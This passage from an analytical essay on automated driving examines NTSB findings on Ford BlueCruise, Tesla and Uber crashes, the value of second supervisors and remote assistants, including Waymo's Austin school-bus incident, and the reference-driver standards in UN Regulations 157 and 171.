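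The evidence for overreliance is indirect because the NTSB could not interview either driver. In San Antonio, the evidence is the alerts, the driver's pattern of glances, and signs that he understood the system. The finding is plausible because research that the NTSB reviews shows that people use phones and screens more, and look away for longer, when partial automation is on than when they drive themselves. But no recording shows how the driver used his navigation screen when he drove without BlueCruise. In Philadelphia, investigators did not know how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise, and alcohol alone might have made her careless.

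In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford stresses that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and calls alcohol a key factor in the two incidents. That finding is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about how Ford designed the system. For example, the speed control is designed not to respond to a parked car at 75 mph.

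The second point fits Philadelphia better than San Antonio, where the Ford driver showed no signs of intoxication and the drunk driver was in the Honda. Alcohol may explain why the Honda was in the lane, but not why the Ford driver failed to avoid it. Shepardson reports for Reuters that Ford also said, more accurately, that one of the two Mach-E drivers was impaired.

BlueCruise may well make attentive drivers safer, but a system that does this can still increase the total number of crashes if it also makes more drivers inattentive. Suppose inattentive drivers crash five times as often as attentive ones, and 5% of drivers are inattentive at any moment. If attentive drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20. Now suppose automation cuts the crash rate of both groups by 10% but doubles the inattentive share to 10%. The average becomes 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 4.5 =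 1.26, which is 5% more crashes. Whether this happens on real roads depends on how strongly automation changes attention.

NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy says in remarks published by the agency that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids automatic lane-centring because she knows she will get distracted. The Volvo results for drivers who still had to steer support her choice.

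### Which recommendations would have made a difference

Drivers can currently switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and the NTSB asked Ford to prevent this. That change would not have affected either crash, because neither driver had switched the braking off.

Limiting speed looks more promising for Philadelphia. The Mach-E has a system that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but drivers can use BlueCruise without this system or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The Ford was going more than 65 mph in a 45 mph zone, so the NTSB infers that the system was off. Slowing the car to 65 mph, the most the system would have allowed, would have added only about 0.6 s to the time available for braking. At 45 mph, the car would have had nearly four extra seconds, and the emergency braking would have been more likely to work. The NTSB recommends that the permitted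 margin above the speed limit take account of traffic, the road and what the system can do.

The NTSB wants Ford's driver monitoring to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require the same of all new cars with partial automation. It also repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving when they do. Such a system could have stopped the Philadelphia driver before she set off, but a requirement limited to new vehicles would not have stopped the 1999 Honda in San Antonio.

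Ford updated BlueCruise after the crashes. Homendy said that both crashes would still have happened with the updated version, according to an earlier report by Shepardson.

### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Two crashes are too few to show whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous on average. In a 2024 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared the crash rates of cars with partial automation with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. According to the NTSB's summary, partial automation did not lower crash rates once the researchers accounted for differences such as headlight quality. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

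This choice of comparison matters because emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes even without automatic steering. A buyer who replaces an old car with one that has the full package may be safer, but possibly only because of those features.

The study also has limits. It covered Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017, which are older than the Mach-E and had no hands-free mode. It therefore only indirectly supports the broader view, reported by Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, that hands-free systems don't improve safety. Comparing cars that have a system with cars that lack it also dilutes any effect, because drivers use the system for only part of their mileage. If they use it for a share *f* of their miles, and it multiplies the crash rate on those miles by *r*, the car's overall crash rate changes by the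 factor

1 − f·(1 − r)

With *f* at 10%, a system that prevents a fifth of the crashes on those miles lowers the overall crash rate by only 2%, and one that causes a fifth more raises it by 2%. A study would need a very large number of crashes to distinguish these effects, so a finding of no overall difference is compatible with moderate benefit or moderate harm during use.

Studies of behaviour give more reason to expect harm, though they do not measure crashes. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated things at the wheel. Some apparent differences between drivers may therefore come from the cars they own. One carmaker's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, also led to considerably more unrelated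 activity at the wheel than its earlier ones.

### Tesla crashes and the gaps in federal reports

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Tesla's partial automation, Autopilot. Its first Autopilot investigation was of a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip, but the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. Investigators also examined Tesla crashes in Culver City and Delray Beach, and in every case found that the driver was inattentive because of relying too much on Autopilot.

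Those Teslas used force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, and the NTSB urged carmakers to find a better measure. Ford's camera was an improvement because it followed the driver's eyes. But both systems measure something that usually accompanies attention, so both can fail to detect a driver who is not supervising. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else, or face the windscreen while reading a phone.

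Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. These counts are not adjusted for how many cars each company has on the road or how far people drive with the system on, so they do not show that Tesla's system is about 70 times as dangerous as Ford's.

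The companies also learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla identified 83% of its reported incidents from data that its cars transmitted. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. The NTSB concludes that the federal database probably misses many crashes. It recommends that new cars with partial automation automatically notify their manufacturers of crashes, and record whether the system was on and what alerts the driver received. Shepardson reports that NHTSA still had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the NTSB published these findings in spring 2026.

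## Professional supervisors: test drivers and remote assistants

The two Ford drivers were ordinary owners. Nobody had trained them to supervise or checked how well they did it. A company that tests self-driving cars can choose its supervisors, train them, pay them and film them at work. If lapses came mainly from ignorance or lack of motivation, professionals should miss fewer failures than owners and differ less from one another. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how far one company's selection and training fell short of producing such supervisors.

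### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, and a 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

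| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | no detection yet | looks down |
| 5.6 s | detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 s | classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | looking down |
| 2.6 s | classifies her as a bicycle | looking down |
| 1.5 s | plans to steer round an unknown object | looking down |
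| 1.2 s | predicts a collision but holds back the brakes | looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | disengages | starts to steer |

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

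By 1.2 s before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². For such emergencies, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. If the crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the car would only slow gently. Uber expected the operator to deal with these emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

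Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. This left the operator as the only safeguard against a mistake by Uber's software. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 s before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

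Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the 39 minutes she spent on public roads. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 s, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. Marc Green reports that she said she was using a messaging app for work.

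### How Uber chose, trained and checked its operators

Uber accepted only applicants with at most three minor driving violations in the previous three years and no serious ones in the previous seven. The operator met this standard, though a stricter one might have excluded her because she had two speeding violations in the two years before Uber hired her. But past violations predict crashes only weakly, as the year-long driving studies found, and they are even worse at predicting how someone will behave while a car drives itself.

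Uber's training took at least three weeks. On a closed course, trainees practised scanning for pedestrians crossing illegally, using motorised dummies. They then had to pass a written test and a driving test, and a mentor rode with them on public roads. Uber had prepared the operator for almost exactly the hazard she met, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor in the crash.

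At the end of 2017, Uber also gave the operator an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A company has to measure attention to reward it, and Uber hardly measured it. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the video of her.

Regular checks would have taken little time. In Tempe, Uber employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. Watching five minutes of video per operator would have taken each supervisor about 80 minutes a week. Almost any five minutes of video from the night of the crash would have shown the operator looking down repeatedly.

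Uber's few checks give limited evidence of how its operators differed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. Uber did not watch most operators' video, so 18 is a minimum and cannot be used to calculate a rate. Still, the operator in the crash was not the only one who used a phone at work.

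Uber could have made better use of the cameras to find out how much of the variation in looking away came from lasting differences between operators. Its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, so it could have compared many people on the same road and each person across many shifts. Dismissing operators would have helped if the same few kept looking away, but shorter shifts would have helped more if nearly everyone looked away late in a shift. Following up on the nine retrained operators would also have shown whether retraining worked.

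### Whether the operator or the job explains the crash

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that the NTSB should have listed the working conditions first. The operator had driven the same loop more than 70 times without a crash, and the NTSB accepts that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation. In Green's view, nobody could have stayed attentive in that job, and Uber had the time and knowledge to redesign it, whereas the operator had a few seconds to prevent the crash.

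He also objects to the term "automation complacency". If the only evidence that someone was complacent is that they stopped watching, calling them complacent does not explain why they stopped. The observable facts are that the person completed dozens of uneventful laps and looked away.

Green's argument is persuasive as a guide to preventing the next crash. A replacement operator would have faced the same monotonous loop, with the same missing safeguards and little chance that anyone would review the video. But this doesn't show that every operator would have behaved as this one did. She had put her phone in the centre console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and the show was already streaming when she reached the public road. Boredom on that drive therefore cannot have made her start the show, although she may have come to believe from earlier drives that doing so was safe. Video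 of other operators after 70 laps could have tested Green's claim. If most of them spent a third of their time looking away, the job would be enough to explain her behaviour.

Green goes further and says that the supervisor's looking away had no effect on the outcome, because very few supervisors would have avoided the pedestrian even if they had been watching the road. Whether he is right depends on when a supervisor watching the road would have noticed the pedestrian.

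The NTSB reasons that the driver would have had a good view from 3.9 s before impact, when the car left a curve 74 m away and the pedestrian was entering the next lane. At the car's speed, a driver who braked at 7 m/s² would then have had about 2.3 s to respond. Most of the drivers surprised by a foam block or a falling gantry responded faster, but the foam block appeared in daylight and straight ahead. In the video from Uber's car, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 s before impact, which would leave just 0.6 s to respond. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. A police officer driving slowly towards a colleague in dark clothes similar to the pedestrian's could see her when the car was 194 m from the crash site, though the officer knew what to look for.

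A driver might have avoided the pedestrian just by slowing down. In most of Volvo's simulations, braking 1.4 s before impact gave her time to walk clear. An attentive person driving an ordinary car would therefore probably have missed her or hit her at a much lower speed.

An attentive supervisor might have done worse, since the median high-trust driver on the Volvo test track was looking at the obstacle but started steering only 1.1 s before reaching it. This supports Green's view that watching the road would not have guaranteed a rescue, but his claim that looking away made no difference is too strong.

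### What a second supervisor adds

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat who recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

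The benefit of a second supervisor depends on whether the two people miss the same failures:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has)

If two supervisors each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, only 4% of failures get past both. If they always miss the same failures, 20% get past both and the second supervisor adds nothing. In every row of the next table, each supervisor misses 20% of failures on average, but the reasons differ from row to row.

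| Why their misses coincide | Failures that both miss |
|---|---|
| they coincide only by chance | 4% |
| on the monotonous half of the driving each misses 35%, on the other half 5% | 6% |
| nobody can catch one failure in ten, and each misses 11% of the rest | 11% |
| they always miss the same failures | 20% |

Monotony affects both people at once because they sit through the same quiet hours, but in this example it matters much less than failures that nobody can catch, such as when a pedestrian is hidden until the last moment. Two people can also share a wrong expectation. If both have seen the car stop for pedestrians all week, both may wait for it to stop for the next one.

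Reliance on each other causes a different problem, because it makes each person less attentive than they would be alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. If having a colleague raises each person's miss rate from 20% to 45%, the pair miss about 20% of failures even if their misses are independent, about the same as one person working alone. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 36 people checked a highly reliable automated process in a simulated chemical plant, either alone or with a partner. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on whether social loafing cancels the advantage of a second person, and whether feedback on each person's own performance helps. According to its subtitle, four eyes don't see more than two "if everyone turns a blind eye".

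A second person can help even when some supervisors are consistently bad. In the divided group described at the start, a quarter of drivers miss every failure, and a second warning did not help. But if a company pairs drivers from that group at random, only about 6% of the pairs will consist of two people who miss every failure. The company should also change the pairs regularly, or the same 6% of cars will have no effective supervisor on any trip.

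The person in the passenger seat usually has to warn the driver, which takes time. If a colleague in Tempe had noticed the pedestrian 3.9 s before impact and shouted a second later, the operator would have had 1.5 s to look up and brake before Volvo's system would have braked. Many people could do that, but with little time to spare. Uber's second operator might also have been looking at the laptop.

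A colleague in the car might have been more useful earlier in the drive, when they would probably have noticed a television show playing and could have objected or reported it. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, but an operator who worked alone had no colleague there to do so.

Uber's crash records are too sparse to measure the effect of changing from two operators to one. From September 2016 to March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and people vandalised a stopped test car in two. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator justifiably swerved away from an oncoming vehicle but hit a parked car. To compare one operator with two, a researcher would need the distance driven under each arrangement and the number of failures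 that operators corrected, since crash records leave out successful interventions.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited each person to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. This gave the driver individual feedback, but the colleague in the passenger seat could still stop watching unnoticed. Uber also began leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, and in Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. These changes to the car left fewer failures for a human to catch.

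### Remote assistants

Robotaxis without anyone at the wheel still get help from remote assistants, who work in offices and respond when a car asks how to proceed. Because the car starts the exchange, the assistant does not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. On the other hand, the assistant may never learn of a hazard that the car has failed to notice. The main risk is a wrong answer:

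unsafe moves = requests × share that get unsafe advice × share of that advice the car follows

If a fleet's cars asked for remote help 10,000 times a day, one answer in 1,000 was unsafe, and the cars followed half of the unsafe answers, they would make five unsafe moves a day. These numbers are invented because the real ones are not public. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote assistants intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey wants federal rules for remote assistance and his report criticizes the industry, but it relies on the companies' own answers.

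Waymo's remote assistants vary the most in location and qualifications. Its chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of them work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Waymo later told Markey that half of its assistants are overseas, and that those assistants need a local driving licence but not an American one. The other six companies use no overseas assistants, and all of their assistants hold American licences except a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

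A licence shows that someone once met a minimum standard. It matters most for rules that differ between countries, which may include when to stop for a school bus. It can't make assistants equally careful, because licensed drivers differ widely, as the earlier cases show.

Markey's office also collected figures on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. The average one-way delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility and 200 at Nuro. At Motional, signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. The longest delays were 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

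These network delays do not include the time a person takes to look at the scene and decide. Waymo's use of overseas staff adds about 0.2 s to each exchange, which matters little when the car has stopped to wait for an answer. People's response times to the same hazard often differ by more than 0.2 s.

Delay matters more when the assistant drives the car remotely. Tesla's assistants can do this at up to 10 mph, and at that speed the car moves 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, so Tesla's missing delay figure would be the most useful one to have.

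Waymo replied that network infrastructure matters more than physical distance. All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on out-of-date guidance that conflicted with reality or created a risk. Several also said that a car generally pulls over or otherwise reaches a safe state if it loses contact with its assistant. If these protections worked perfectly, a careless assistant could at worst delay the passengers.

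### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows that safeguards can fail to stop a remote assistant's unsafe answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up students on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but hit nobody.

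The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so this error did not come from Waymo's overseas staff. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car moved off, and a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them too. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the scene or answered too quickly. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

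In this case, the assistant's advice made the car less safe. The car had stopped correctly and would have stayed within the law if it had waited. It followed the advice even though its sensor data had been enough to make it stop and request help. Cars refer difficult cases to assistants, so the software and the assistant are likely to fail in the same situations. Whatever makes a bus hard for the software to recognise may also make it hard for a person to recognise through the same cameras.

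Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The fifth was behind the Waymo and passed after it did, perhaps taking its departure as a sign that the road was clear.

Most of the reported violations in Austin cannot simply be attributed to this assistant. Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses there at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In December, Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software responsible. Waymo says that none of the incidents led to a collision and that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States. The share of encounters that end in a violation may therefore be small, but the national total does not show how large that share is in Austin.

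An assistant who wrongly says that the bus is inactive may cause the car to hit a child, while the opposite error only makes the car wait a little longer. A company could therefore let one assistant keep a car stopped but require two to agree before it passes a possible school bus. If each assistant wrongly cleared one active bus in 100, and their errors were independent, both would make this error for one active bus in 10,000. To keep their errors close to independent, the company should have the second assistant answer without seeing the first one's reply, preferably using a different camera view.

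## Rules that assume one standard driver

A company can film, test or replace the people who supervise its cars, but road engineers and regulators have to write rules without knowing who will be driving. They often assume one driver with fixed abilities. When a regulator uses this imagined driver as the standard for an automated car, it is called a reference driver. The abilities they choose determine which drivers a road protects and which crashes an automated car is expected to avoid.

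### Road design: a driver who takes 2.5 seconds

American road engineers try to ensure that drivers can always see far enough ahead to stop. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, whose design guide most states follow, assumes a perception-response time of 2.5 s and braking at 3.4 m/s². Roughly nine in ten drivers respond faster than that, and roughly nine in ten brake harder. With these values, the stopping formula used earlier gives a sight distance of 183 m at 100 km/h.

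Because both assumptions are cautious, a driver who is worse than the standard in one respect can often compensate in the other. The table shows how hard different drivers would have to brake to stop within 183 m.

| Speed | Response time | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² |
| 100 km/h | 3.5 s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 120 km/h | 2.5 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 120 km/h | 3.5 s | 8.4 m/s² |

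A driver who reacts slowly but is travelling at the design speed can still stop by braking firmly. One who reacts slowly and is also speeding needs nearly all the grip of a dry road to stop, and would probably hit the obstacle on a wet one. The rule also does not protect a driver who looks at a phone for the whole 183 m.

The same engineers assume a much quicker driver at traffic lights, where the guideline response time is 1.0 s. That was the median at the Madison junctions, so about half the drivers there were slower. Some of the difference is justified because drivers expect a light to change but not an obstacle beyond a crest. However, the two rules also protect different shares of drivers.

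### Regulation 157: a driver who brakes after 1.15 seconds

UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The 2023 text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets specific rules for some hazards and requires the car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" in other situations.

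The regulation offers two computer models of this driver as guidance. Both can brake but not steer. One of them, called the fixed-delay model here, responds in these steps when a car from the next lane cuts in:

1. It ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 s to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 s to start braking.
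4. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s.
5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.6 m/s².

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that Japanese experts based this model on emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. They favour basing such models on skilled drivers, because an automated car that only matches a poor driver could still be unsafe.

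Suppose the model is driving at 108 km/h and a car 30 m ahead in the next lane is travelling at 72 km/h, so the gap closes by 10 m every second. The other car starts to move over at a sideways speed of 1 m/s.

| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the other car starts to move sideways | 30 m |
| 0.4 s | it is 0.375 m off centre | 26 m |
| 0.8 s | the model has judged the risk | 22 m |
| 1.5 s | the model starts braking | 15 m |
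| 2.1 s | the brakes reach full force | 9 m |
| 3.1 s | the two speeds are equal | 5 m |

The model avoids this crash with 5 m to spare. If the other car had started to move over less than about 25 m ahead, the model would have hit it, and the regulation's guidance would class the crash as unpreventable. According to the regulation, an automated car may still be able to avoid some of these crashes.

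For cut-ins, the regulation also has a binding formula. If the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > c/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *c* is the closing speed, and the time to collision is measured from when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The formula allows for 0.35 s of delay and then braking at 6 m/s². In the example, the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. If the other car had to move 0.85 m to reach the marking, the gap would have been about 23 m when it started to move. The formula is therefore slightly stricter than the fixed-delay model in this case.

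The model would have performed far better than many of the supervising drivers on the Volvo test track. It would have stopped about 8 m short of the obstacle, assuming that the lead car moved aside at 1 m/s, while 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle.

### The reference drivers in 38 real near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models against real drivers. They selected 38 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 recordings in which another car had cut in and the driver had braked. They reconstructed each event, removed the driver's braking so that the car kept its speed, and let each model brake instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

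| | Fixed-delay model | Path-prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and no crash followed | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The fixed-delay model was slower to brake than the human drivers, mainly because it did not brake until the other car had left the middle of its lane. Most of the humans (63%) braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the model did so in only 35% of the events where it braked.

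The standard driver's delay also stays the same however fast the other car moves over. By the time the standard driver brakes, the other car has moved 0.375 + 1.15·*u* metres sideways, where *u* is its sideways speed in m/s. At 0.5 m/s that is 0.95 m, so a car that started 0.85 m from the lane marking is just over it. At 1.5 m/s it is 2.1 m, and the car is well into the lane. All three crashes involved fast cut-ins like this.

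In the earlier example, a driver who brakes as hard as the model but starts 0.5 s sooner can avoid a car that moves over from 20 m ahead. The binding formula requires an automated car to avoid the collision only when the other car is at least about 23 m ahead, and the model driver can do so only from about 25 m. An automated car could therefore meet the standard for approval and still hit a vehicle that a typical driver in these recordings would have avoided.

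The path-prediction model has the opposite fault. It checks whether the other car could reach its path before it has passed:

side gap/sideways speed < (gap ahead + both car lengths)/closing speed + 0.1 s

The model then brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s², after a delay of 0.75 s. At the same two speeds, with cars 4.5 m long and a side gap of 1.7 m, it brakes at 4 m/s² if the other car is 60 m ahead and drifts sideways at only 0.25 m/s. It does so even though the other car would need more than three seconds to reach the lane marking and may never cross it.

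In five of the near-crashes, this model braked more than two seconds before the human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, published earlier by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested both models in ordinary motorway traffic. Olleja and colleagues report that the path-prediction model often braked in that test for cars that never left their lane. A regulator who relied on that model might blame an automated car for crashes that no reasonable driver could have avoided. Manufacturers might also make their cars brake for harmless drifting, which would surprise the drivers behind.

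The comparison favours the human drivers because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. A model that was equally good overall could still do worse on those events. This probably isn't the main reason the model did worse, since only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. But Olleja and colleagues also left out distracted drivers and those who steered, and two thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35. The fixed-delay model crashed in 3 of the 24 events that needed a response (95% confidence interval about 3% to 32%), so its crash rate is less well established than the delay itself.

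Only one driver appears twice in the sample, so the recordings can't show how much of the variation in when drivers brake comes from lasting differences between them. They can still show whether a model brakes at a typical moment.

### Ten seconds to take over

Regulation 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. The car keeps driving during this time, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin this stop immediately.

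For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore needs information about the event at least 524 m before reaching it.

In the earlier lognormal example, one takeover in 370 took longer than ten seconds. The rule covers those drivers too, because the car can stop without them. The time limit determines how often cars stop in traffic, which carries its own risks, but a slow takeover does not automatically cause a crash. The regulation also requires the car to stop for a stationary vehicle at any speed the system operates at. Ford's speed control was not designed to do this above 65 mph.

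The car must also check that the particular person in the seat is available. It needs at least two separate signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, from the last 30 s. Without them, it warns the driver and, at most 15 s later, issues a takeover request. A driver could therefore be asleep for 45 s before the request. That would be dangerous at Level 2, but a Level 3 car is supposed to handle hazards itself during that time.

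### Regulation 171: a driver who keeps supervising

At Level 2, the human has to meet the standard. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The UNECE (2024) states in its introduction to the rules that the driver remains responsible and that the systems must not harm road safety or the driver's control of the car. The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged and to step up its warnings if not.

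A monitoring rule has to define supervision by what sensors can measure, usually hand position and gaze direction. Many of the Volvo drivers who crashed would have met such a standard, because neither measure shows whether a driver is waiting for the car to act.

A fixed time limit also suits some drivers better than others. Older people tend to need a longer look to detect a hazard, so a rule that accepted a 0.3 s glance would count some of their checks as complete when they had not had time to finish them. A longer minimum would suit more people but lead to more warnings for those who detect hazards quickly. Drivers who find the warnings annoying may switch the assistance off or look for ways to satisfy the sensors.

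How safe a fixed warning time is also depends on the road. With a five-second limit, as in the Mach-E, a car travels 69 m before the warning at 50 km/h and 181 m at 130 km/h. A driver can stay within the limit in both cases but be in far more danger in one.

### Careful, competent and always looking

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not specify how quickly such a driver reacts or how hard they brake. British courts already use a similar standard to judge careless driving, but they apply it after the event, when they can consider the weather, the traffic and what the driver could see. A manufacturer needs to know beforehand what its car must do.

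Careful driving also involves more than avoiding collisions. A car that follows closely but brakes very well might pass a collision test, though few people would call its driving careful. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise simulation tests for concentrating on crashes and propose a framework for judging driving behaviour as a whole, in tests and after cars are on the road.

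Waymo's reference driver is more specific. It is never impaired, always has its eyes on the conflict and responds to surprising evidence, as in the Waymo researchers' model described earlier. Its response time therefore varies with the situation, unlike the fixed-delay model's. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach for future standards.

The standard driver is deliberately better than drivers as a whole. More than half of the drivers in Markkula's main analysis of rear-end emergencies had looked back at the road late. Leaving these drivers out makes the standard harder for an automated car to meet. But using the same standard driver to estimate how well a Level 2 car and its owner will do together would be misleading, because looking away is one of the main ways owners fail.

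### Crash rates: an average that includes drunk drivers

Crash-rate studies compare how often automated cars crash per mile with the rate for everyone else on the same roads, including people who are drunk, asleep or on the phone, so they do not need an imaginary driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in July 2026, is the largest independent comparison covered here. It compares driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers in the same places and years.

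Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles with no one at the wheel and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
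| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

We would expect a driver that never looks away to cause far fewer rear-end collisions, as the Waymo did. Being hit from behind depends more on other drivers, so a smaller fall in those collisions is plausible.

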